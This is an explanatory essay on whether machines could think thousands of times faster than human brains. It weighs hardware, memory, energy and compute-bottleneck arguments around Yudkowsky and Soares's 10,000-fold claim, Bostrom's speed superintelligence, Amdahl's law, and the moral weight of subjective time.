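Many critics of the passage thought a spike does far more computation than a thousand transistors can. Suppose a spike reaches 1,000 synapses and each multiplies the signal by a connection strength. A circuit that multiplies 16-bit numbers takes roughly 5,000 simple logic gates with four transistors each. A thousand of these circuits contain 20 million transistors, so a thousand transistor operations would be far too few for even this simple model of a spike.

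Defenders of the book replied that the thousand refers to operations in sequence. All the multipliers can work at the same time, so adding more of them makes the machine larger without making it slower. The receiving neuron then has to add up its inputs. Adding 1,000 numbers in pairs takes ten rounds, and if each multiplication or addition takes eight clock cycles, the whole chain takes

(1 + 10) × 8 = 88 cycles

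This is well within the allowance of a thousand. The critics were right about the total, but the book's calculation doesn't depend on it. The passage is easy to misread, since "1,000 transistor operations" could reasonably mean all the operations that a spike requires.

The length of the chain is still uncertain, because it depends on how closely the machine has to imitate a neuron. Digital simulations usually advance in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, so they need a hundred steps for every 10 milliseconds of brain activity. If each step takes 88 cycles, D is 8,800 and the speed-up falls to about 1,100. If a mind depended on molecular events that the machine had to simulate in one-microsecond steps, D would be 880,000 and the machine would be only about 11 times faster than a brain.

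Yudkowsky and Soares estimate how quickly a machine could do the abstract work of human-style thinking, and say explicitly that they don't mean a simulation at the level of individual neurotransmitters. They also leave out the computation a neuron performs before it fires. They write that nobody agrees on how many transistors that would take, but that they would be surprised if it required a chain of well over a thousand operations. They call their assumptions very generous, which seems right if a neuron mostly adds up its inputs, but too confident if its timing and internal chemistry also matter.

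### Enough hardware to work in parallel

The total number of operations matters again for building the machine, and estimates of it vary widely. In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Erdil uses 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second for the human brain, about as many as one H100 chip can perform. NIST, the US standards agency, gives 10¹⁸. A machine 10,000 times faster than a brain would need the arithmetic of about 10,000 H100s by Erdil's figure and about 10 million by NIST's. AI companies already run clusters of more than 10,000 such chips, but nobody has one with 10 million.

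*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* gives a lower estimate, arguing that a single gaming graphics processor would probably be enough for human-level intelligence at human speed. Such estimates differ partly because they measure different things. A report from Open Philanthropy compares asking how much computation matches a brain to asking how many bricks are "equivalent" to a steel bridge. One can work out how many bricks would make a bridge that carries the same traffic, but the steel bridge doesn't contain any particular number of bricks. Likewise, an engineer can estimate how much arithmetic would be enough to match a brain at some task, but the brain doesn't perform a fixed number of multiplications.

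This uncertainty affects the price of a fast mind more than its maximum speed. If the hardware were a thousand times too small, W/P rather than D would set the time per step, and the machine would run slower until its owner added more chips.

### Reading and sending the data

Critics also object that computers spend much of their time moving data rather than calculating. One calculation from the debate over the book shows how large this effect can be. It represents 7,000 fully connected neurons as a 7,000 by 7,000 matrix of connection strengths and estimates how long an H100 needs to update them.

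A single update in the example multiplies one matrix by a list of 7,000 activity levels, which takes 98 million operations. The critic who proposed the example got about a millisecond, or more than a million clock cycles, for multiplying two such matrices together, which takes nearly 700 billion operations. At its peak rate, an H100 could do the arithmetic for a single update in about 50 nanoseconds, 200,000 times faster than a neural step of 10 milliseconds. But if each connection strength takes two bytes, reading them all from the chip's main memory takes about 30 microseconds, which reduces the speed-up to about 340 times.

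The same problem would affect a machine with as many connections as a brain. Suppose 100,000 H100s share 100 trillion connections of one byte each, so that each chip stores a billion. The chips could do the multiplications for one neural step in about a microsecond, which would match the book's factor of 10,000. But each chip would need 0.3 milliseconds to read its billion connections from memory, so the machine would be only about 33 times as fast as a brain, while using 70 megawatts.

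The machine could save time by skipping neurons that aren't firing. If neurons average one spike a second, only about 1% of them fire during a 10-millisecond step. The engineer who commented on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* says graphics processors gain little from this sparsity, because the active connections are scattered irregularly through memory. The engineer expects future chips to support it and to run perhaps a hundred times faster as a result.

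With a saving of that size, each chip would spend only 3 microseconds per step on reading. But the chips would also have to exchange spikes, and by Erdil's estimate a single exchange between H100s takes at least 6.8 microseconds. Together these delays limit the speed-up to about 1,000 times, a tenth of the figure in the book.

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* tries to compare brains and computers by communication instead of arithmetic. It uses traversed edges per second (TEPS), the number of connections in a large network that a computer can follow each second. It puts the brain at between 18 and 640 trillion TEPS, at most about ten times as many as the supercomputers of the time. A brain sped up 10,000 times would need at least 180 quadrillion. TEPS measures throughput, so it leaves out the delay before each message arrives.

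Because of similar delays, the four Graphcore chips that hold the speed record for simulating a patch of cortex take about 810,000 clock cycles for every 10 milliseconds of brain activity, instead of the book's thousand. Defenders of the book can reply that these delays come from how engineers arrange transistors. A chip with its own storage and multiplier for every connection would not need to fetch data from distant memory. BrainScaleS-2 is built somewhat like this and runs its neurons a thousand times faster than biology. So data movement is a strong objection to a factor of 10,000 on existing AI chips, but a weaker one for purpose-built machines.

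### Speed or throughput

In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Erdil objects to using clock rates at all and recommends comparing minds by how much arithmetic they do. A typical language model of early 2024 needed 10¹¹ to 10¹² operations per token, so the brain, at 10¹⁵ operations a second, has enough computing power to generate 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second with such a model. Erdil concludes that those models did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense.

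That comparison mixes up throughput and latency. A typical model must perform about 200 matrix multiplications in sequence for each token. If neurons performed each one in a single 10-millisecond step, a token would take two seconds, however much arithmetic the brain could do in that time. A brain running the model could produce thousands of tokens a second only by working on thousands of texts at once.

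Erdil also suggests comparing all AIs with all people. Eight billion brains at 10¹⁵ operations a second each come to 8 × 10²⁴ operations a second in total. If the world's AIs did orders of magnitude more arithmetic than that, Erdil would accept that their thinking had become faster than humanity's "in some important sense". This is a useful measure of how much thinking gets done, but it doesn't show that any single AI thinks fast, because each could still take as long as a person to solve a problem.

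Erdil's argument about clock cycles is stronger. The book allows a thousand cycles for a neural step, but an A100 needs more than 6,000 for even its smallest matrix multiplication.

### The argument from power density

Some defenders of the book get a similar factor by comparing power density, the heat produced in a given space, instead of clock rates. They estimate that silicon's power density is about 10,000 times the brain's. In their view, the brain runs far below the speed that physics allows because evolution had to work with living cells, a limited food supply and weak cooling. They argue that once programmers can run the brain's algorithms on silicon, the higher power density should make those algorithms run much faster.

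The estimate of 10,000 is plausible. The brain releases about 15 watts per litre. Chips that give off 700,000 watts per square metre, stacked a centimetre apart, release 70,000 watts per litre, nearly 5,000 times as much. Stacking them more closely would raise the ratio but leave less room for coolant.

The argument assumes, however, that silicon needs no more energy than a brain for the same amount of thinking. The Graphcore chips use at least 17,000 times as much energy per synaptic event as a brain does. At that efficiency, a litre of stacked chips would process only about a quarter as many synaptic events per second as a litre of brain. A machine 10,000 times faster than a brain would need 37,000 times the brain's volume, about 48 cubic metres, and would use 3.4 gigawatts. Power density therefore supports the book's factor only if engineers either close most of the efficiency gap or supply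 the machine with the output of several large power stations.

*Brain Efficiency* offers another reason for the brain's slowness. With fixed power, a machine can run many connections slowly or a few quickly. Ten watts will run about 100 trillion synapses at the brain's speed, but only 10 billion at 10,000 times that speed if each operation uses the same energy. Cannell argues that the large, slow machine is more capable, because a mind that learns needs somewhere to store what it has learned. On this view, evolution produced a good design for 10 watts, but a machine with a megawatt could have both the memory and the speed.

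### Knowing what to compute

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that fast hardware is not enough. They expect computers to outpace people soon after programmers find out how to make them do "the right sort of computations at all", and cite pocket calculators as a precedent.

In the comments on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Erdil estimated that computers multiply 32-bit numbers at least ten billion times faster than people do, but that language models write only about 20 times faster than a person types. Both tasks run on similar transistors, but a processor has a circuit that multiplies two numbers in a few clock cycles, while the only known way for a machine to write a good essay takes an enormous number of operations.

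Fast components let a machine get by with an algorithm that takes far more steps than a brain would. The first program to match people at a difficult task may therefore lose most of its speed advantage to extra steps, and programmers can recover some of it later by finding algorithms that take fewer.

Commenters on the essay discussed whether machines are always faster than people once they can do a task equally well. One suggested a cautious rule that wherever a machine-learning system reaches human level, it should be possible to make it do the task significantly faster than a human. Another knew of no clear counterexample, except possibly correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move. Erdil objected that the stronger claim, that AI has always been far faster, is a tautology, because people tend not to count a task as solved while the machine still takes too long over it.

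Learning speed is another test of the argument. Cannell calculated in *Brain Efficiency* that a program which learned as much per clock cycle as a human brain, at a clock rate a million times higher, would fit ten years of practice into about five minutes. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that taught itself board games, needed about 30 hours to reach the level of human champions. That is still about 2,900 times faster than ten years, but hundreds of times slower than the calculated five minutes. AlphaZero also trained on many chips at once, so a single chip would have taken longer.

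The brain is much slower than its parts would suggest. *Brain Efficiency* puts the average rate at which a single neuron sends information at about 10 bits a second. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister found that a whole person produces information at about the same rate. They cite a record for solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded, in which the player memorised the cube in about 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so the player took in roughly 12 bits a second, despite having billions of neurons available. Predicting a person's speed from the speed and number of their neurons would give an answer wrong by many orders of magnitude, and a prediction based on transistors could go wrong in the same way.

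### Cannell's comparison with an artificial brain

Cannell accepts that brains are about a million times slower than computers, but argues in *Brain Efficiency* that even a superintelligence on conventional hardware could not think much faster than an artificial brain on equivalent hardware at the same clock rate. In other words, a cleverer design would add little speed. Machines could still think much faster than people under this claim, since an artificial brain with a fast enough clock could be a million times faster than a living one.

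A brain takes only about ten to a hundred steps to recognise a scene or make a simple decision, and Cannell doubts that any circuit could do the same work in far fewer. If he is right, the fastest possible minds would have to resemble brains, since they would need circuits that are just as shallow.

This is convincing for vision, because a machine might replace 15 steps with 10 but could hardly replace them with 0.01. Cannell extends the conclusion to other kinds of thought because the cortex appears to use similar circuits everywhere, and the area that normally handles sight can learn to process sound if it receives different inputs. But similar circuits can run procedures of different lengths. Someone who spends five minutes multiplying two ten-digit numbers on paper has time for 30,000 neural steps, while a processor can do the same multiplication in a few clock cycles.

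Cannell excludes such tasks in one footnote and the methods people use to discover theories or make plans in another. The near-minimal number of steps therefore applies to quick, practised reactions. For an afternoon's work on a proof, a machine with better methods might need far fewer steps than an artificial brain, and could finish much sooner at the same clock rate.

### What counts as modern hardware

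Much of the dispute over the 10,000-fold claim comes from the phrase "modern hardware". Yudkowsky and Soares say their figure holds even for an AI limited to such hardware, which many critics took to mean the graphics processors that companies use today, with their slow memory and delays between chips. On that reading the claim is wrong, because a cluster of 100,000 H100s would run a brain-sized network only tens of times faster than a brain, or about a thousand times faster if it could skip the silent connections.

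The supplement to If Anyone Builds It explains that Yudkowsky and Soares meant present-day transistors in whatever arrangement suits the task, and that they use these as a lower limit on what is physically possible. The critics' points about memory and software do not refute this version of the argument, and at least one critic who had called the argument "utterly false" later withdrew the objection. But Yudkowsky and Soares are partly responsible for the confusion. They also write that digital minds could be overwhelmingly faster on hardware that existed in 2025, and no existing machine has its transistors arranged in the way they describe.

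The remaining disagreements are factual. Yudkowsky and Cannell still differ over how close the brain is to the physical limits on energy use. This affects how much a fast mind would cost to run, but the book's speedup is possible even by Cannell's figures. At the brain's efficiency, a machine 10,000 times faster would need about 100 kilowatts.

Erdil and the engineer agree on the speed of light but disagree about how easily a machine with separate hardware for every connection could avoid delays between its parts. Erdil calls the design speculative, while the engineer thinks it needs only known technology and a great deal of money.

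How many operations must run in sequence behind each neural step is a question for neuroscience. If the number is around a thousand, as Yudkowsky and Soares suppose, a purpose-built machine could come close to their figure of 10,000 times the speed of a brain. If it is closer to a million, the same transistors would make the machine only about ten times as fast.

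## Thought experiments about fast minds: what they could do and how time would seem to them

If machines thought thousands of times faster than people, the world around them would still move at its usual speed. Bostrom uses the term "speed superintelligence" for a mind that can do what a human mind can do, but much faster. The simplest example is an emulation, a program that imitates a human brain closely enough to think as it does, running on fast hardware. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reprints Bostrom's description of one. At 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

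Bostrom imagines a mind running at 10,000 times human speed whose friend drops a teacup. The cup seems to sink towards the carpet for several hours, which gives the mind time to order a new one, read a couple of papers and take a nap. Several hours is an overestimate for a fall of one metre, which takes 0.45 seconds and would seem to last 75 minutes. If the friend spoke at 150 words a minute, the mind would seem to wait 67 minutes for each word.

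Messages from far away would also seem slow to arrive. Light in an optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so someone in London who sends a question to New York must wait at least 56 milliseconds for an answer. That wait would seem like nine minutes to a mind running 10,000 times faster than a person's, and more than 15 hours to one running a million times faster. Such delays also limit the size of the machine the mind runs on.

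According to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom suggests that a fast mind could avoid some of the waiting by being very small or living in a virtual world. Small limbs can move faster than large ones, and a virtual world can run at whatever speed its computer allows.

### Can speed replace better thinking?

Bostrom distinguishes a mind's speed from its quality, by which he means the ability to do intellectual work that people can't do in practice. In principle, enough speed could make up for any lack of quality. A person with pencil, paper and unlimited time can follow any computer program step by step, including the program of a much cleverer machine. But somebody would have to write that program first, and the person following it would not need to understand the result.

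Thinking faster helps little when a mind solves a problem by trying every combination. A puzzle with n yes-or-no choices may need 2ⁿ attempts, so a mind that thinks 10,000 times faster can handle only about 13 more choices in the same time, and one that thinks a million times faster only about 20 more. Insight could help more than speed, because a better method might avoid the search altogether.

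Speed doesn't enlarge a mind's working memory either. People can hold only four or five items in mind at once, Bostrom notes. He suggests that a machine with a larger working memory might grasp complicated relationships intuitively. A sped-up person could take notes very quickly but would still have to work through such a relationship piece by piece. Bostrom compares this difference in quality of thinking to the difference between humans and other animals. A chimpanzee running 10,000 times faster would have nearly two centuries of thinking time every week but probably still wouldn't prove a theorem.

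Bostrom expects that each kind of superintelligence could eventually create the others. A fast mind, for example, could spend its extra time designing a better mind. This is plausible if the fast mind starts with the abilities of a good engineer, but it assumes that the design work is mainly thinking.

A single fast mind can also replace a group by doing each member's work in turn. A group benefits from having members who know different things and approach problems differently, but *Superintelligence 5* argues that one fast system could try different approaches at different times. But an emulation of one person might keep returning to the same ideas. It would also need some protection from ageing, because at 10,000 times human speed it would go through 80 years of experience in less than three days.

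### Amdahl's law

A mind that thinks 10,000 times faster won't finish a project 10,000 times sooner if part of the project consists of waiting. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made a similar argument in 1967 about computers with many processors, and engineers now call the resulting formula Amdahl's law. Suppose thinking takes up a fraction p of a project's time and becomes S times faster, while everything else takes as long as before. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

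1 / ((1 − p) + p/S)

As S grows, p/S approaches zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p). For example, a project might take 100 days, ten of which are spent waiting for an experiment to finish. At 10,000 times human speed, the 90 days of thinking would take 13 minutes, but the experiment would still take ten days. Even unlimited thinking speed could not make the project more than ten times faster.

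| Share of time spent waiting | Gain at 10 times human speed | At 100 times | At 10,000 times | Highest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 99 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 91 | 909 | 1,000 |

If waiting takes up a tenth of the time a person spends on a task, a mind 100 times faster already gets most of the possible gain in speed. Being thousands of times faster makes much more difference only for work that is almost pure thought, such as mathematics.

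The law assumes a fixed amount of waiting, but a fast mind could try to reduce it. At 10,000 times human speed, the ten days of waiting would seem like 274 years, which the mind could use to get more out of earlier results or plan a better experiment. If it found a way to halve the waiting, the highest possible gain would rise from 10 to 20.

### Limits outside the mind

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, discussed what would hold back fast minds in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). The essay imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Amodei names five limits on what they could do:

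- The outside world has its own pace. Cells take time to grow, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- Some fields lack data. Particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are chaotic, so even a very intelligent mind could predict them only slightly further ahead.
- Laws, habits and the need to avoid harming people rule out some shortcuts.
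- Physical laws, such as the speed of light, can't be broken.

Amodei expects most of these limits to loosen over time. Biologists might, for instance, learn from cells in a dish what now takes experiments on live animals. He guesses that with many more talented researchers, biology's most important discoveries could come at least ten times as often, partly because scientists could have made many of the past ones years earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

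The CRISPR example is good evidence that a shortage of ideas can delay science by decades. But some of Amodei's tenfold gain would come from pursuing many discoveries at once, which increases the number made in a given time without making any one of them arrive ten times sooner. For example, a trial that has to follow patients for five years would still take that long.

### Would faster researchers speed up AI?

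Experiments in AI research are computer runs, so the wait for results depends on how much computing power is available. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a 2025 thought experiment by Greenblatt and Lifland, compares three imaginary companies with the same total computing power.

| Company | Time to work | Researchers and engineers | Progress, by Greenblatt's guess |
|---|---|---|---|
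| SlowCorp | 1 week | 800, none better than today's median | at most 0.1 |
| NormalCorp | 1 year | 4,000 | 1 |
| AutomatedCorp | 50 years | 200,000, all world-class | about 20 |

AutomatedCorp is an imagined company whose AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people. Greenblatt, the main author, argues that anyone who expects SlowCorp to fall far behind should also expect AutomatedCorp to get far ahead, unless today's companies happen to be at the point where more labour stops helping. The factor of 50 includes a threefold gain from working around the clock, so the AIs would need to think at most about 17 times faster than people. By Amdahl's law, a twentyfold gain is possible only if unavoidable waiting takes up no more than 5% of research time.

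The comparison may not work in both directions. A farmer with a hundredth of the usual water would grow much less wheat, but one with a hundred times as much would hardly grow more on the same land. Greenblatt doubts that AI research happens to be at a point where less would hurt a lot and more would barely help, because the computing power available to it grew more than ten-million-fold between 2012 and 2025. Critics answer that the largest models grew too, so the number of experiments near that size may not have risen much.

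Economists describe how well one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. In a common formula, L is the amount of thinking, K the computing power and a the weight given to thinking:

output = (a L^ρ + (1 − a) K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

More thinking can raise output without limit if σ is above 1, but K limits output if σ is below 1. Amdahl's law has the same form as this formula with σ = 0.5. When σ is zero, the two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, so extra thinking does not raise output without extra computing power.

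*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated σ for research at leading AI companies using two models and got opposite results. In the first, thinking and computing power are strong substitutes. In the second, which allows for experiments that must grow along with the largest AI models, σ is close to zero. Which result is right depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

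Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, also call the evidence on computing power mixed. They add that training a leading model can take three months or more. Three months would seem like 2,500 years to a mind 10,000 times faster than a person. Researchers could avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving a model they had already trained, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much progress this would allow.

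The AI researchers would also need computing power for their thinking. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) counts this separately from the computing power for experiments and training. A company with a fixed number of chips has to divide them among the three, so running its researchers faster leaves fewer for their experiments. METR (2026), which measures the abilities of AI systems, accepts that shortages of data or computing power could make an acceleration fizzle out, but says it can't rule out a substantial one.

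Even without any waiting, research may get harder as the easy discoveries run out. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* counted significant advances in four lists and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The commenter, whose data are unpublished, blames the way science is organised, because scientists can't read most of what their colleagues write. A fast mind could read it all. But a physicist in the same discussion thinks the problems have become harder. After a simple experiment on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, each of the physicist's next experiments had to be much more complicated, and thinking faster would not bring back the easy ones.

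Chan and colleagues cite estimates that extra effort in AI research has so far produced enough progress to overcome this effect. They calculate that if this continued after full automation and nothing else slowed the work, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. The calculation leaves out the waiting, so it doesn't show how much waiting would matter.

### More code, but few more releases

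Speeding up one part of a job can speed up the whole job by much less, as software development already shows. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, comparing those who began using AI tools with similarly active developers from the same week a year earlier. Three generations of tools together increased the number of commits, or recorded sets of changes, by 180%, but the number of projects developers worked on rose by 50% and the number of releases by only 30%.

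The 180% rise in commits includes the effect of the newest tools, which work without supervision, but the 30% rise in releases does not. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity*, a September 2026 article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, that these tools can't release software, so the team did not calculate their effect on releases. Without them, commits rose by about 140%, still far more than 30%.

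Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still do, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output and human effort at the next stage, so the two are even harder to substitute for each other than in Amdahl's law. If both had equal weight in the formula above, an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by only 26%.

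The study illustrates the cap but doesn't measure what a fast mind could do. The slow steps were mostly human work, and a mind that could do the whole job would speed those up too. The tools also differ from a faster programmer, because they may write more code than a task needs or code that takes longer to check. The study was also observational, although its design reduces the risk that the results reflect developers adopting AI just as they were getting busier for other reasons.

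Even if a machine did all the programming, it might still have to wait for customers, who think at human speed, to find its software. In four large app stores, the number of new apps generally rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. People may need time to find new apps, or many of these apps may have been poor.

### Does a fast mind have more experience per hour?

Some philosophers ask whether a mind running at twice the speed has twice as much experience per hour. Suppose a computer runs an emulated person through the same simulated day twice, once in 24 hours and once in 12. The emulation has the same thoughts in the same order both times. Sandberg (2018) points out that people notice time mostly by how events change relative to one another, so speeding everything up equally would make no difference. The emulation couldn't tell the two runs apart. If it is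 conscious, both runs seem to contain the same amount of experience, so the faster one would contain twice as much per hour.

Measuring pain and happiness only by clock time has odd results. A simulated toothache would count as twice as bad if the computer ran at half speed, although the emulation would notice no difference. If an hour of emulated thought costs about the same at any speed, as Hanson expects, running a happy emulation a thousand times slower would count as creating a thousand times as much happiness for the same money.

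If experienced time determines how bad pain is, an hour of pain at 10,000 times human speed is as bad as almost 14 months of pain at human speed. Carl Shulman and Bostrom argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that some digital minds could benefit far more than people from the same resources, partly because of their speed. The argument from speed assumes that the fast mind is conscious and that its experienced time matters morally, and both assumptions can be disputed.

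The philosopher Andreas Mogensen disputes the second. *Welfare and felt duration* (2023) grants that subjective duration seems to be what matters, because we should judge how well a life goes from the point of view of the person living it, but argues that no known account of subjective duration makes this plausible. A summary for a wider audience, *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, concentrates on pain. Everyone agrees that a longer pain is worse, but it is unclear which kind of duration makes it so.

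Subjective duration is hard to define. It might be how long an experience seems to last, but an hour in a waiting room can seem longer than an hour at the cinema without making a headache proportionally worse. It might be the number of mental steps, but steps have no natural size. A computer can simulate the same neurons in steps of 0.1 milliseconds or 1 millisecond, and counting steps would imply ten times as much experience in the simulation with the shorter steps. Biological time works as a measure for an emulation, but a language model has no biological original for comparison.

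For the emulation that lives through the same day twice, both runs last equally long by all three measures. The case for counting experienced time is therefore strongest when the same mind runs at two speeds. This doesn't prove that any of the measures matters for welfare, and they are little help in comparing a person with a different kind of mind.

### Flickering lights and animal time

Some researchers have looked at how quickly animals see for clues to how time seems to them. A flickering light looks steady if it flashes fast enough, and the rate at which this happens is called the flicker-fusion rate. For people it is about 60 flashes a second in good light, while some birds and flies can follow more than 100. If flies feel pain, and if a higher rate means that more experience fits into each second, an hour of pain might be worse for a fly than for a person.

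Fast vision may go with a fast nervous system, since an animal that has to catch insects or dodge predators gains little from fast eyes unless the rest of its nervous system can keep up. But the flicker-fusion rate directly measures only vision, and experimenters often record it from the eye rather than from the animal's behaviour. For example, the flesh fly's light-sensing cells respond faster than the fruit fly's, but this doesn't show that its whole brain runs faster.

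The rate also changes with conditions that seem to have little to do with experienced time. In dim light, the human rate falls to around 20 flashes a second, but time doesn't seem to pass three times as quickly. Measuring hearing instead would give a different rate, because people can detect gaps of a few thousandths of a second between sounds. A camera that takes 1,000 pictures a second can follow a faster flicker than any animal can, but it presumably experiences nothing.

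Even a reliable measure could be misapplied. If an animal had twice as much experience per hour as a person, one day of its pain could count as two. Someone who also doubled the animal's moral weight because of its faster experience would be counting the same difference twice.
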